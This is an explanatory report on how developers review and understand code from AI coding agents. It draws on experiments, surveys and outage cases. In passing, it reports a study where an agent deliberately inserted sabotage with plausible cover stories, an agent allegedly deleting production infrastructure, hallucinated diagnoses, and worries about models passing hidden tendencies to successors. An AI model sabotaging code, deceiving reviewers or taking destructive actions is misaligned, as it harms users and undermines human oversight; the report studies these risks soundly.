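Asking developers how thoroughly they had checked would have been a little more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings were only useful for comparing a person's own checks, because someone who generally gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more thorough than someone who gave low ones.

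Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so five more minutes on the unsuccessful tasks wouldn't necessarily have led to a fix. On successful tasks, participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% versus 43%). They may have been reading or thinking, but a tool that measures engagement by clicks and keystrokes would record this as inactivity. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

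Participants who were more skilled in Python resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at finding these defects, though they had presumably seen agents fail before.

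### Where the checking broke down

Most participants did make an effort. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each case, and the 43 failures ended at different points:

| Where the attempt ended | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
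| Tested a plausible risk, but an unrelated one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

Participants had the most trouble deciding what to test. In about four-fifths of the failures, the participant never produced a result that could have revealed the problem. When participants did produce such a result, they fixed the defect in 26 of 35 cases.

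The least-noticed defect shows why. The task was to combine overlapping classes held in the same room. If one class runs from 9:00 to 10:30 and another from 10:00 to 11:00, the function should merge them into a single block from 9:00 to 11:00. A class from 9:00 to 10:00 followed by one from 10:00 to 11:00 should stay separate, because the first ends just as the second begins. The correct condition for merging is:

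`next_start < current_end`

The agent's code had one extra character:

`next_start <= current_end`

With "less than or equal to", the code also merges the back-to-back classes, because 10:00 equals 10:00. Overlapping classes still merge and classes with a gap between them stay apart, so a participant could run a dozen reasonable examples and see nothing wrong unless one example included back-to-back classes. Only 1 of 12 people fixed this defect, and the group's average confidence was 4.08 out of 5.

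By contrast, 9 of 12 fixed a defect in the billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would see a balance of $50 instead of zero. The requirements mentioned refunds, so it was natural to try one. The missing ownership check in the deletion endpoint is probably somewhere in between. One test would expose it, but the developer would have to log in as one customer and try to delete another, which isn't part of using the feature normally.

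Some participants handed the checking to the agent as well. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, unusual inputs that code often gets wrong. Another had it write tests and then ran them, which can work if the person understands what the tests cover. A third participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capitalization mattered, so they tried it themselves and the code failed.

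Participants caught 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose better checks and interpreted the results better. Seeing their first-round scores may have helped. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain the improvement, since every participant saw their scores and there was no comparison group. Most developers never get such a score at work, and an undetected defect may not cause trouble for months.

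### After a visible failure

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure by the agent, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as suggestive evidence that people become more alert after a failure and relax again after a single success.

This fits earlier research on complacency, but the evidence is weak. The 11 cases came from only six people. More importantly, if alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate for silent defects that came before a visible failure. Instead, it was 1 in 11. Perhaps a correct result right after a failure is especially reassuring, or perhaps those six people were unusually poor at finding defects. The 50% rate immediately after a failure is also not much higher than 39%.

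If the effect is real, occasional obvious mistakes would not reliably keep developers careful, because developers would have plenty of time to relax between failures when an agent usually succeeds.

### How far the results apply to real projects

The experiment used short functions, deliberately planted errors and a small sample. The 39% average depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, since catch rates ranged from 8% to 75%. The participants also had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more on a serious task. Professional developers working on their own software would have more reason to look closely and know more about what could go wrong.

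Other differences probably made the defects easier to find than they would be at work. Each participant had one function to check, a complete list of requirements and a warning that the automatic checks were limited. Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses, which must have reminded them that someone was studying them. A developer with a 5,000-line diff has far more code to search and often no full list of requirements. The results therefore suggest that the amount of code isn't the only problem, because participants missed most of the silent defects even when they had very little to read.

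The experiment also had no plan mode. Participants received ready-made requirements and never approved an approach, so the experiment can't show whether planning helps people find defects. Writing down what must be true of the code might help developers think of better tests, but approving a sensible plan might also make the code seem safer to them than it is.

Long and colleagues cite a larger experiment, with more than 100 developers and mistakes that were harder to find. The agent deliberately inserted sabotage, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring system displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason for failure was barely reviewing the code (67%), followed by a plausible cover story from the agent (22%). Deliberate sabotage is not a fair measure of how many ordinary bugs people miss, but developers also describe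 minimal review in interviews.

Many reviewers say they are more careful with code from an agent. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written ones, 61% said they require more evidence. When they are still uncertain, 44% said they block approval of AI-written pull requests, compared with 19% for human-written ones. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written pull requests, and more of them wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves (55% versus 29%), which is close to what the successful participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did.

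It is unclear whether people follow these standards when they actually review code. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Labeling the change as human-written or AI-written made no statistically detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

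## What developers understand of code an agent wrote

A developer can find a defect without understanding the code around it. Someone testing the account-deletion feature, for example, could discover the missing ownership check without opening a file. But someone who can explain every step of the deletion code may still miss the defect because they never wondered whether a customer could send another customer's account number.

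Finding errors matters most before a change goes live, while understanding the code matters more afterwards, when a developer has to trace a missing invoice or add a thirty-day grace period. Understanding also helps with review, because a reviewer who knows what the code is meant to do can check whether it does that. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyzes practitioners' comments, quotes one practitioner who finds AI-generated code harder to review because "you're reconstructing intent".

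Some teams knowingly put off understanding their code. A practitioner quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward."

Individual lines of agent-written code are usually easy to read. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files from three agents and classed more than 90% of the language constructs as basic, which is broadly similar to human code. But this method rates only the language features, not how hard it is to understand how the parts fit together or why they are there.

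### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers usually test people's understanding of code in four ways:

| Measure | Example for the account-deletion code |
|---|---|
| Recall | Which of these functions does your code contain? |
| Purpose | What is this piece of code for? |
| Predicted effect of a change | What would happen to the invoices if someone removed the "cascade" setting? |
| Extension | Add a thirty-day period in which customers can change their minds. |

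Each measure has a weakness. Recall questions reward people for remembering names they could look up in seconds. A good programmer may be able to answer questions about purpose and effect from general knowledge. Success at extending the code depends partly on how good the original code was.

Working code is not reliable evidence that a developer understands it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar project. For eight of them, success at the task matched their ability to explain the solution. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the code, and the other passed few but explained it well.

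An earlier experiment, *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. Fifteen graduate students added one feature to a 3,818-line project without Copilot and then another with it. They did significantly better work with Copilot, but their comprehension scores didn't improve. They always used Copilot second, after half an hour in the project, so if anything the order should have raised those scores.

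### An experiment with 54 students

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code an agent has just written for them. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column.

The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two AI tools, both running GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files, showed its edits as diffs that the student could accept or reject, and summarized what it had done. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only generic snippets a few lines long, so these students had to write the code or adapt the snippets themselves. The researchers gave the comparison group a chatbot instead of no AI because people in no-AI groups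 often use AI anyway.

The students didn't know that a test would follow. Afterwards they answered 12 questions about their own code, without seeing it except for short pieces included in some questions. Agent users had built more accurate games in less time, but they did much worse on the questions:

| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
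| Pick out your own code from two versions that do the same thing | 59% | 96% |
| Choose the purpose of a piece of code | 63% | 86% |
| Predict the effect of a change | 74% | 75% |

Averaging the four rows gives about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users. The overall difference has a Cohen's d above 0.80, which is conventionally considered a large effect. This means the gap between the averages is more than 0.8 times the typical spread of scores.

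The widest gap is in recognizing one's own code, where agent users did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. This may be the least worrying result, since a developer rarely needs to remember which of two equivalent versions is in a file. The gap on questions about the code's purpose is more serious, because those questions included the code and agent users still often couldn't say what it was for.

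The two groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, so agent users weren't worse at every kind of understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code. The first explanation seems doubtful, because both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

Agent users scored lower even though they had diffs and summaries, which are meant to help people follow an agent's work. Nothing required them to read either one. One student said, "I didn't have to think at all", and several saw no need to review the changes because they could preview the game.

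Agent users finished sooner and ended up with more code, about 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83 for chatbot users. Chatbot users might have scored higher partly because they spent longer with a smaller program, not only because they wrote more of it themselves.

In both groups, students who scored higher on a web-programming quiz beforehand understood their code better. But in the agent group, novices' games were as accurate as experts', so a teacher or manager who looked only at the finished games would have had little chance of telling who understood their code.

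The students judged their own understanding fairly well, as their ratings of it correlated with their scores. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, confidence barely predicted who had fixed the silent defects. It may be easier to notice that a program is unfamiliar than that it contains a particular bug.

Students preferred the agent anyway. Even the chatbot group, which hadn't used the agent in the study, rated how much they would prefer an agent for future tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. The option to switch between the two scored slightly higher, at 4.1. One agent user rarely reviewed the code despite believing this would be "detrimental in the long run".

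### Extending the code without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their games: a win for occupying all four corners, colored symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier started with more complete games but did only slightly better on the new features, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

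Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to divide this difference into parts. Agent users gained an estimated 17.7 percentage points from having a more accurate first version and lost 20.4 points from understanding it less well. Other factors added 6.5 points, an amount too small to distinguish from zero:

17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8 percentage points

Controlling for initial accuracy means comparing students whose first versions were equally good. This removes the 17.7 points and turns the agent users' small lead into a deficit of roughly 14 points, which suggests that their lead came from the code they started with rather than from knowing it better.

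That adjustment is useful for studying comprehension but less useful for choosing a tool, because the better first version is a real benefit of using an agent. Students who had an agent ended up with extended games that were, on average, at least as good as those of students without one. Most developers would also use the agent again to add the new features. Their weaker understanding of the code is a bigger problem when they can't use the agent, for example during an outage, or when it keeps failing to fix a bug.

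Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, the experiment is good evidence that using the agent lowered comprehension scores. The 20.4-point estimate is less secure, since they didn't randomize comprehension itself. A more motivated student, for instance, might both learn the code better and work harder on the new features.

### Prompting and accepting habits

About 79% of the agent group's prompts copied requirements from the instructions. The 25 students who did this at least once averaged 65% on comprehension. Nine students sometimes translated a requirement into code terms, for example by naming the page element that should display a message, and they averaged 74%.

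Scores also varied with how students reviewed edits. The tool automatically accepted any pending edits when a student sent another prompt. The six students who let this happen averaged 62%. Seven students accepted changes one file at a time and averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's 84%.

These findings are associations, because the students chose their own habits. Someone who knows the name of a page element can write a more technical prompt and will probably also find the code easier to understand. The students who reviewed file by file had scored higher on the background quiz (71%) than those whose edits went through automatically (60%). The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but a 12-question quiz can't measure everything a student knows.

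The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, the lowest of any prompting group. They probably asked because they were already lost, and the explanations are unlikely to have harmed their understanding.

Students also understood the code better when the agent had written less of it. Higher comprehension went with fewer lines, a smaller share of comments and lower *volume*, a measure of how much information the code contains:

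volume = N × log₂(n)

N is the total number of symbols and names in the code, and n is the number of different ones. The result for comments is surprising because several students said comments made their code easier to extend. One explained that comments showed where to add a feature, but that the rest was harder to understand because they hadn't fully reviewed the code. Comments may help people find the right place in code they otherwise don't know.

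The experiment has limits. The participants were students earning course credit, the game was small, and the test came immediately afterwards. The agent used a much older model than developers use now. A newer agent might write clearer code, but it would probably also need fewer prompts, so the user would have even less contact with the code. The agent also had no plan mode, and Balepur and colleagues leave open whether one would help.

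### Code written without any AI

The student experiment can't show how agent users compare with people who write all their code themselves, because both groups had AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) offers a closer comparison, although it studied a chat assistant rather than an agent. Its 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers.

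Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with the assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five errors, such as an off-by-one number or a reversed condition, in each finished method and asked the participants to find them.

| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
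| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

People knew code they had produced with AI better than a stranger's code but not as well as code they had written alone. The difference between working alone and with AI was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043, on a measure combining speed and errors found). The assistant saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching. But participants missed 20% of the errors in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and dealing with one missed error could easily take more than ten minutes.

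Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original version, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Remembering helps when someone later breaks working code, but it can't help when the agent's first version is wrong, because the developer has never seen a correct one.

Participants didn't use the time they saved for extra checking. They ran the tests about as often in both conditions, and ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One described this as "tests pass, zap, done". Participants who kept more of the AI's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error, much like the students who copied requirements.

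### Learning a skill and knowing one's own code

Knowing the code of one program is different from having programming skill, which carries over to other programs. An experienced web developer might fail a quiz about a game that an agent built yesterday and still be able to write the same game from scratch, while a beginner who remembers every function in their own game might be unable to build another.

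In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how AI help affects learning. Both did the work at Anthropic, which has no obvious interest in finding that AI help reduces learning. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the full solution if asked.

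All participants then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. They had known a quiz was coming, but the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic (d = 0.738). The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Four people ran out of time, all of them in the group without AI.

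The groups with and without AI differed most on debugging questions and least on code reading. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them something about debugging.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
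| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the assistant debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

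Ten of the twelve people in the top three rows averaged 65–68%, about the same as people without AI, and the 86% comes from only two people. Asking for explanations therefore seems to have preserved learning without improving it. Everyone chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked more questions may have been more interested in the library.

A high school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarized in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), gives better evidence that the kind of help matters. A standard ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, but did not lower exam grades. Because the researchers decided which kind of help students got, the students' own habits are a less likely explanation for the difference.

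AI help can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

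### Whether people who stop writing code get worse at reviewing it

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes *deskilling*, in which an expert stops practicing and gets worse, from *never-skilling*, in which a novice never becomes good. Either could happen to reviewers. The Trio experiment is evidence of never-skilling, but only for one library and about an hour of work. The evidence of deskilling in experienced programmers is much weaker.

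*Agents That Teach* (2026) argues partly by analogy with people who get worse at finding their way when they rely on GPS, or worse at spelling when they rely on spell-check. If programming skill fades in the same way, developers would probably get worse at reviewing code. Skilled students understood their code better in the web-game experiment, and skilled programmers found more silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. But these studies compare different people at one moment, so they can't show that anyone's skill declined.

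Reviewing is also practice, so a developer who reads agents' code all day may forget how to write certain commands and still become better at reading code. The Trio results are consistent with this, since the AI group's disadvantage was smallest on code reading. But the disadvantage was largest on debugging, which is concerning because reviewers need to recognize why code fails.

Developers seem to be writing less code. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. They found that 82% reported spending less time writing code. They also asked about skill development, but the published results don't include the answers. Self-reports would in any case be weak evidence of whether reviewing got worse.

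The longest record of programmers' performance comes from Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. The data don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI help would probably leave: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries.

Among most users, a pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with about 18 points less rating growth after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the average gain. The association was not significant among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, a larger shift toward the pattern was associated with better team results, although this was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that the contests select people who use AI to support their practice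 rather than replace it.

This is weak evidence for deskilling. The association is small, it is with slower improvement, not decline, and people can solve problems at the first attempt for reasons other than AI. Codeforces doesn't supervise its own contests, so its ratings may also reflect AI help. Most importantly, contests test how well people write programs, which may be a poor measure of how well they review them.

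The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. A study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in procedures done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

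Whether this drop reflects lost skill is debatable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly. Doctors may also have paid less attention on days without the AI, which would lower detection even if their skills were intact.

Older automation provides a clearer case. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who lost access to an automated system after using it for more than a decade. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This suggests that people can lose professional skills they stop using, but the accountants had to do the work themselves, whereas a code reviewer judges someone else's work.

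No long-term study appears to have measured whether developers get worse at reviewing code after they stop writing it, and such a study would be difficult to run. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported that more developers were declining to join its productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Researchers might have more success if they let everyone keep their agents, randomly assigned some developers to write a small part of their code by hand, and tested how well both groups reviewed code a year later.

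## What can go wrong when nobody understands the code

Software can run for months even if nobody on the team can explain it. Programmers call the gap between what a system does and what its maintainers know about it *comprehension debt* or *cognitive debt*. Note's *Comprehension debt* credits Jason Gorman, a software trainer, with coining "comprehension debt" in 2025. Duncan (2025) quotes Gorman as saying it occurs "when teams produce code faster than they can understand it".

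It is unclear who coined the term "cognitive debt". Researchers had already used it to describe reduced brain activity in people working with AI when Willison (2025) shared a passage in October 2025 that applied it to AI coding. In February 2026, Storey (2026), who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, called it "a term gaining traction".

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) distinguishes cognitive debt from *technical debt*, which means shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. The account-deletion code could be short, clean and well tested, and the team would still have cognitive debt if nobody knew that deleting a customer also deletes their invoices. Storey uses *intent debt* for missing records of why the code is the way it is.

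### Defects and security flaws that reach users

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, collected hundreds of failures from more than 15 applications built with AI. According to DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), many hidden bugs arise because users base their requests on what they see on the screen, while the agent works on code they don't read. An error that changes nothing on the screen can therefore survive many rounds of requests.

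In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) measured how many problems AI-written code brings into real projects. They found 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's name in 6,299 public GitHub projects. They ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit, then looked at whether the new problems were still in the project's latest version.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of these problems, 89% were *code smells*, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added. But they added more correctness errors than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still there in the latest version.

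The study didn't compare these commits with human ones, so it is hard to say whether 22.7% is high. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. The correctness errors were concentrated in fewer than 1% of the commits, so a typical AI commit had none.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares agents' pull requests with human ones from projects that received both. The study followed merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how many were *reverted*, or undone.

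| Who wrote the pull request | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Human developers | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Cognition's agent Devin differed significantly from human developers. Agents' pull requests were also less likely to contain a risky pattern such as a password written into the code (2.9% versus 4.6%). Kraishan concludes that "the feared debt has not materialized" on these measures.

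This is good evidence against the idea that agent-written code is generally worse than human code, but weaker evidence about code that nobody reads. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and for every agent except Claude Code, the median pull request changed fewer than 100 lines, which a reviewer can read carefully in 15 minutes. People may also have given agents simpler tasks. Nobody reverts a change until they notice a problem, so the deletion endpoint with no ownership check would count as a success until a customer or an attacker found the flaw.

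Managers describe a much worse situation. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, commissioned a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of the leaders said their organization had had an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before the team fully understands it.

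The company Undo benefits if businesses worry about debugging, and respondents largely had to judge for themselves what "linked to" meant. A large company has many incidents in six months, and if most of its code now involves AI, most of its incidents will too.

### Incidents in which AI-written code was at fault

In 2025, a one-word change by a language model caused an outage at Sketch, a company that made a coding agent. The model was reorganizing code and moved a block from one file to another, replacing `break`, which ends a loop, with `continue`, which starts the loop's next pass (Schneier, 2025, *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*). When an error occurred, the program was supposed to record it and stop, but instead it repeated the same step forever and crashed the system.

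The team apparently reviewed the change by hand, since an early commenter on Schneier's post was surprised that they relied on manual review. A diff usually shows moved code as a deletion in one place and an addition in another, without highlighting a word that differs between them. Reviewers who assume the agent copied the block exactly have little reason to compare the two line by line. A person would normally cut and paste the block, which can't introduce this mistake.

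Liu and colleagues describe a second case, in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites. Devin added a function that passed along a variable, `cache`, without defining it, so every call to the function failed. A maintainer removed the mistake 42 days later. It isn't known whether anyone read the code before merging it, but apparently nobody ran the function, since one call would have exposed the error.

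OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, looks like an even better example. Metacast's *The creator of Clawd* (2026) lists an interview with its creator, Peter Steinberger, under the title "I ship code I don't read". Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical.

However, neither source traces a particular vulnerability to code that Steinberger hadn't read. In a later interview, quoted in StationLM's *OpenClaw*, he said that he skips only "the boring parts of code". OpenClaw counted 109 vulnerability reports on GitHub labeled critical and had closed 95 of them as invalid. The other 14 were real, but he could have read the code involved and misjudged it.

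People often group these cases with a different kind of failure. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, took down part of Amazon's cloud service for 13 hours by "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Amazon disputes this and blames human error. If the report is right, the agent's action caused the outage, so better permission checks might have prevented it, but better code review probably wouldn't have. An internal document also reportedly linked an outage of Amazon's store to its coding assistant Q, but that doesn't show that unread code caused it.

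*A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) links some of the November 2026 outages at Microsoft and several other organizations to patches that companies rushed out to fix security flaws that AI had found. Rushed patches are a problem whoever wrote the code, so these outages aren't examples of what goes wrong when nobody understands it either.

Two clear cases are few, given how much code agents write. Serious failures may be rare, but companies also have little reason to publish them, and outage reports seldom record whether anyone understood the faulty code.

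### Slower diagnosis

When customers report missing invoices, a developer who knows that deleting a customer also deletes their invoices can check for that first. A developer who doesn't know this may spend the morning searching the billing code, which is working correctly.

The experiments described earlier give this some support. People took slightly longer to find planted errors in code they had written with AI, and the engineers who learned Trio with an assistant did worst on debugging questions. Evidence from workplaces is thinner. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted Undo's survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Leaders in the survey said their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. But producing code faster would by itself shift the balance toward debugging, and the published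 figures don't show how many hours debugging took before.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee of the company on the days when everything breaks and the employee can't tell why: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

The same report describes a counterexample, in which tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two to three days.

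So a team with an agent may be able to repair a system that nobody on the team understands. This method suits crashes because the agent can check whether each attempt worked. The missing invoices would be harder, because nothing crashes and the database works as configured. An agent can't identify the deletion as a fault without information that the company wanted to keep the invoices. Agents can also mislead people. According to Stokel-Walker, 93% of the leaders in Undo's survey said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis, though Undo sells a product meant to prevent this.

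### Changes that become harder to make

Storey became interested in cognitive debt after teaching a course in which student teams built software products. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

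To change code safely, a developer has to know what else depends on it. Suppose the company wants to give customers thirty days to cancel a deletion. A developer who doesn't know about the invoices might hide the account for thirty days but leave the billing system sending reminders to a customer who thinks they have left. If the agent makes such changes too, each one adds more code that nobody has studied.

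Storey's warning signs include developers hesitating to touch parts of the system, changes having unexpected effects, and the team depending on one or two people who still know how everything works. These seem sensible, but teams showed all of them long before AI. Her account of the students is also a single anecdote with no comparison group, and student projects often ran into serious trouble around week eight before AI too.

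Data from real projects don't yet show that agent-written code is harder to change. For every 100 lines changed, Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits in the next 90 days, compared with 5.3 for pull requests written by humans. Most of that gap comes from dividing by size, because Claude Code's pull requests were nearly ten times as long. The difference in the raw number of follow-up commits was negligible. A low number is also ambiguous, because developers leave code alone both when it works well and when they are afraid to change it.

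Ninety days may be too short. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) sets out to test whether technical debt builds up faster in agent-generated code over successive releases, which is closer to the right question. But it measures the code, and measuring cognitive debt would require testing the people who maintain that code.

### Who answers for the code

Most teams still hold a person responsible for each change. On the blog jedi.be, an engineer points out that "Claude wrote it" is no defense, because engineers answer for everything they approve. Managers are accountable for plenty of work they don't understand, so the engineer's further claim that "you can't be accountable for code you don't understand" isn't literally true. But a responsible person should be able to explain a failure and prevent the next one, and someone who only clicked "approve" may be unable to do either.

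Responsibility for an agent's change can also get lost when the author and the reviewer each rely on the other to read it. Both names appear in the project's history, so the record looks the same as if both had checked the code.

After its outages, Amazon reportedly began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior developers, according to Tech Brew, although a spokesperson disputed that account. A rule like this makes it clear whom to ask after a failure, but it doesn't give senior engineers more time to read the code. If the number of changes keeps growing, they may end up approving changes they haven't read carefully.

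The evidence here is mostly argument. Storey cites a 2026 study of product managers by Ulloa and colleagues. Its title quotes the principle that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". Few people would disagree with that, but it doesn't settle how much of a code change the person approving it has to understand.

### When AI companies use agents to build AI

These problems matter more at companies that develop AI, because some of their code trains and tests the next models. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI's code in April. Coding agents also help build coding agents. Willison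 (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, which people use through Slack, lands 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests.

Suppose an agent writes the program that scores a new model's safety tests, and the program mistakenly leaves out every test that crashed. If the model behaved worst in those tests, its score will look better than it should. A researcher who understands the program might notice that some results are missing, but a plausible score alone gives no reason to check.

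A more speculative worry is that a model with an unwanted tendency could pass it on through code it writes for its successor. Human review is one safeguard against this, alongside tests and monitoring, but it offers weak assurance if the reviewer can't say what the code does. In the sabotage experiment that Long and colleagues cite, nearly all developers missed malicious code that an agent had inserted. Anthropic raises a related concern that if future models build their successors without much human involvement, rare misbehavior could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood".

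Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool and describes Anthropic's practice from the inside, writes in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) that "not every line gets a careful human read anymore". A person still approves what gets merged and decides how closely to review it. *When AI builds itself* gives no figure for how much of the merged code a person has read closely.

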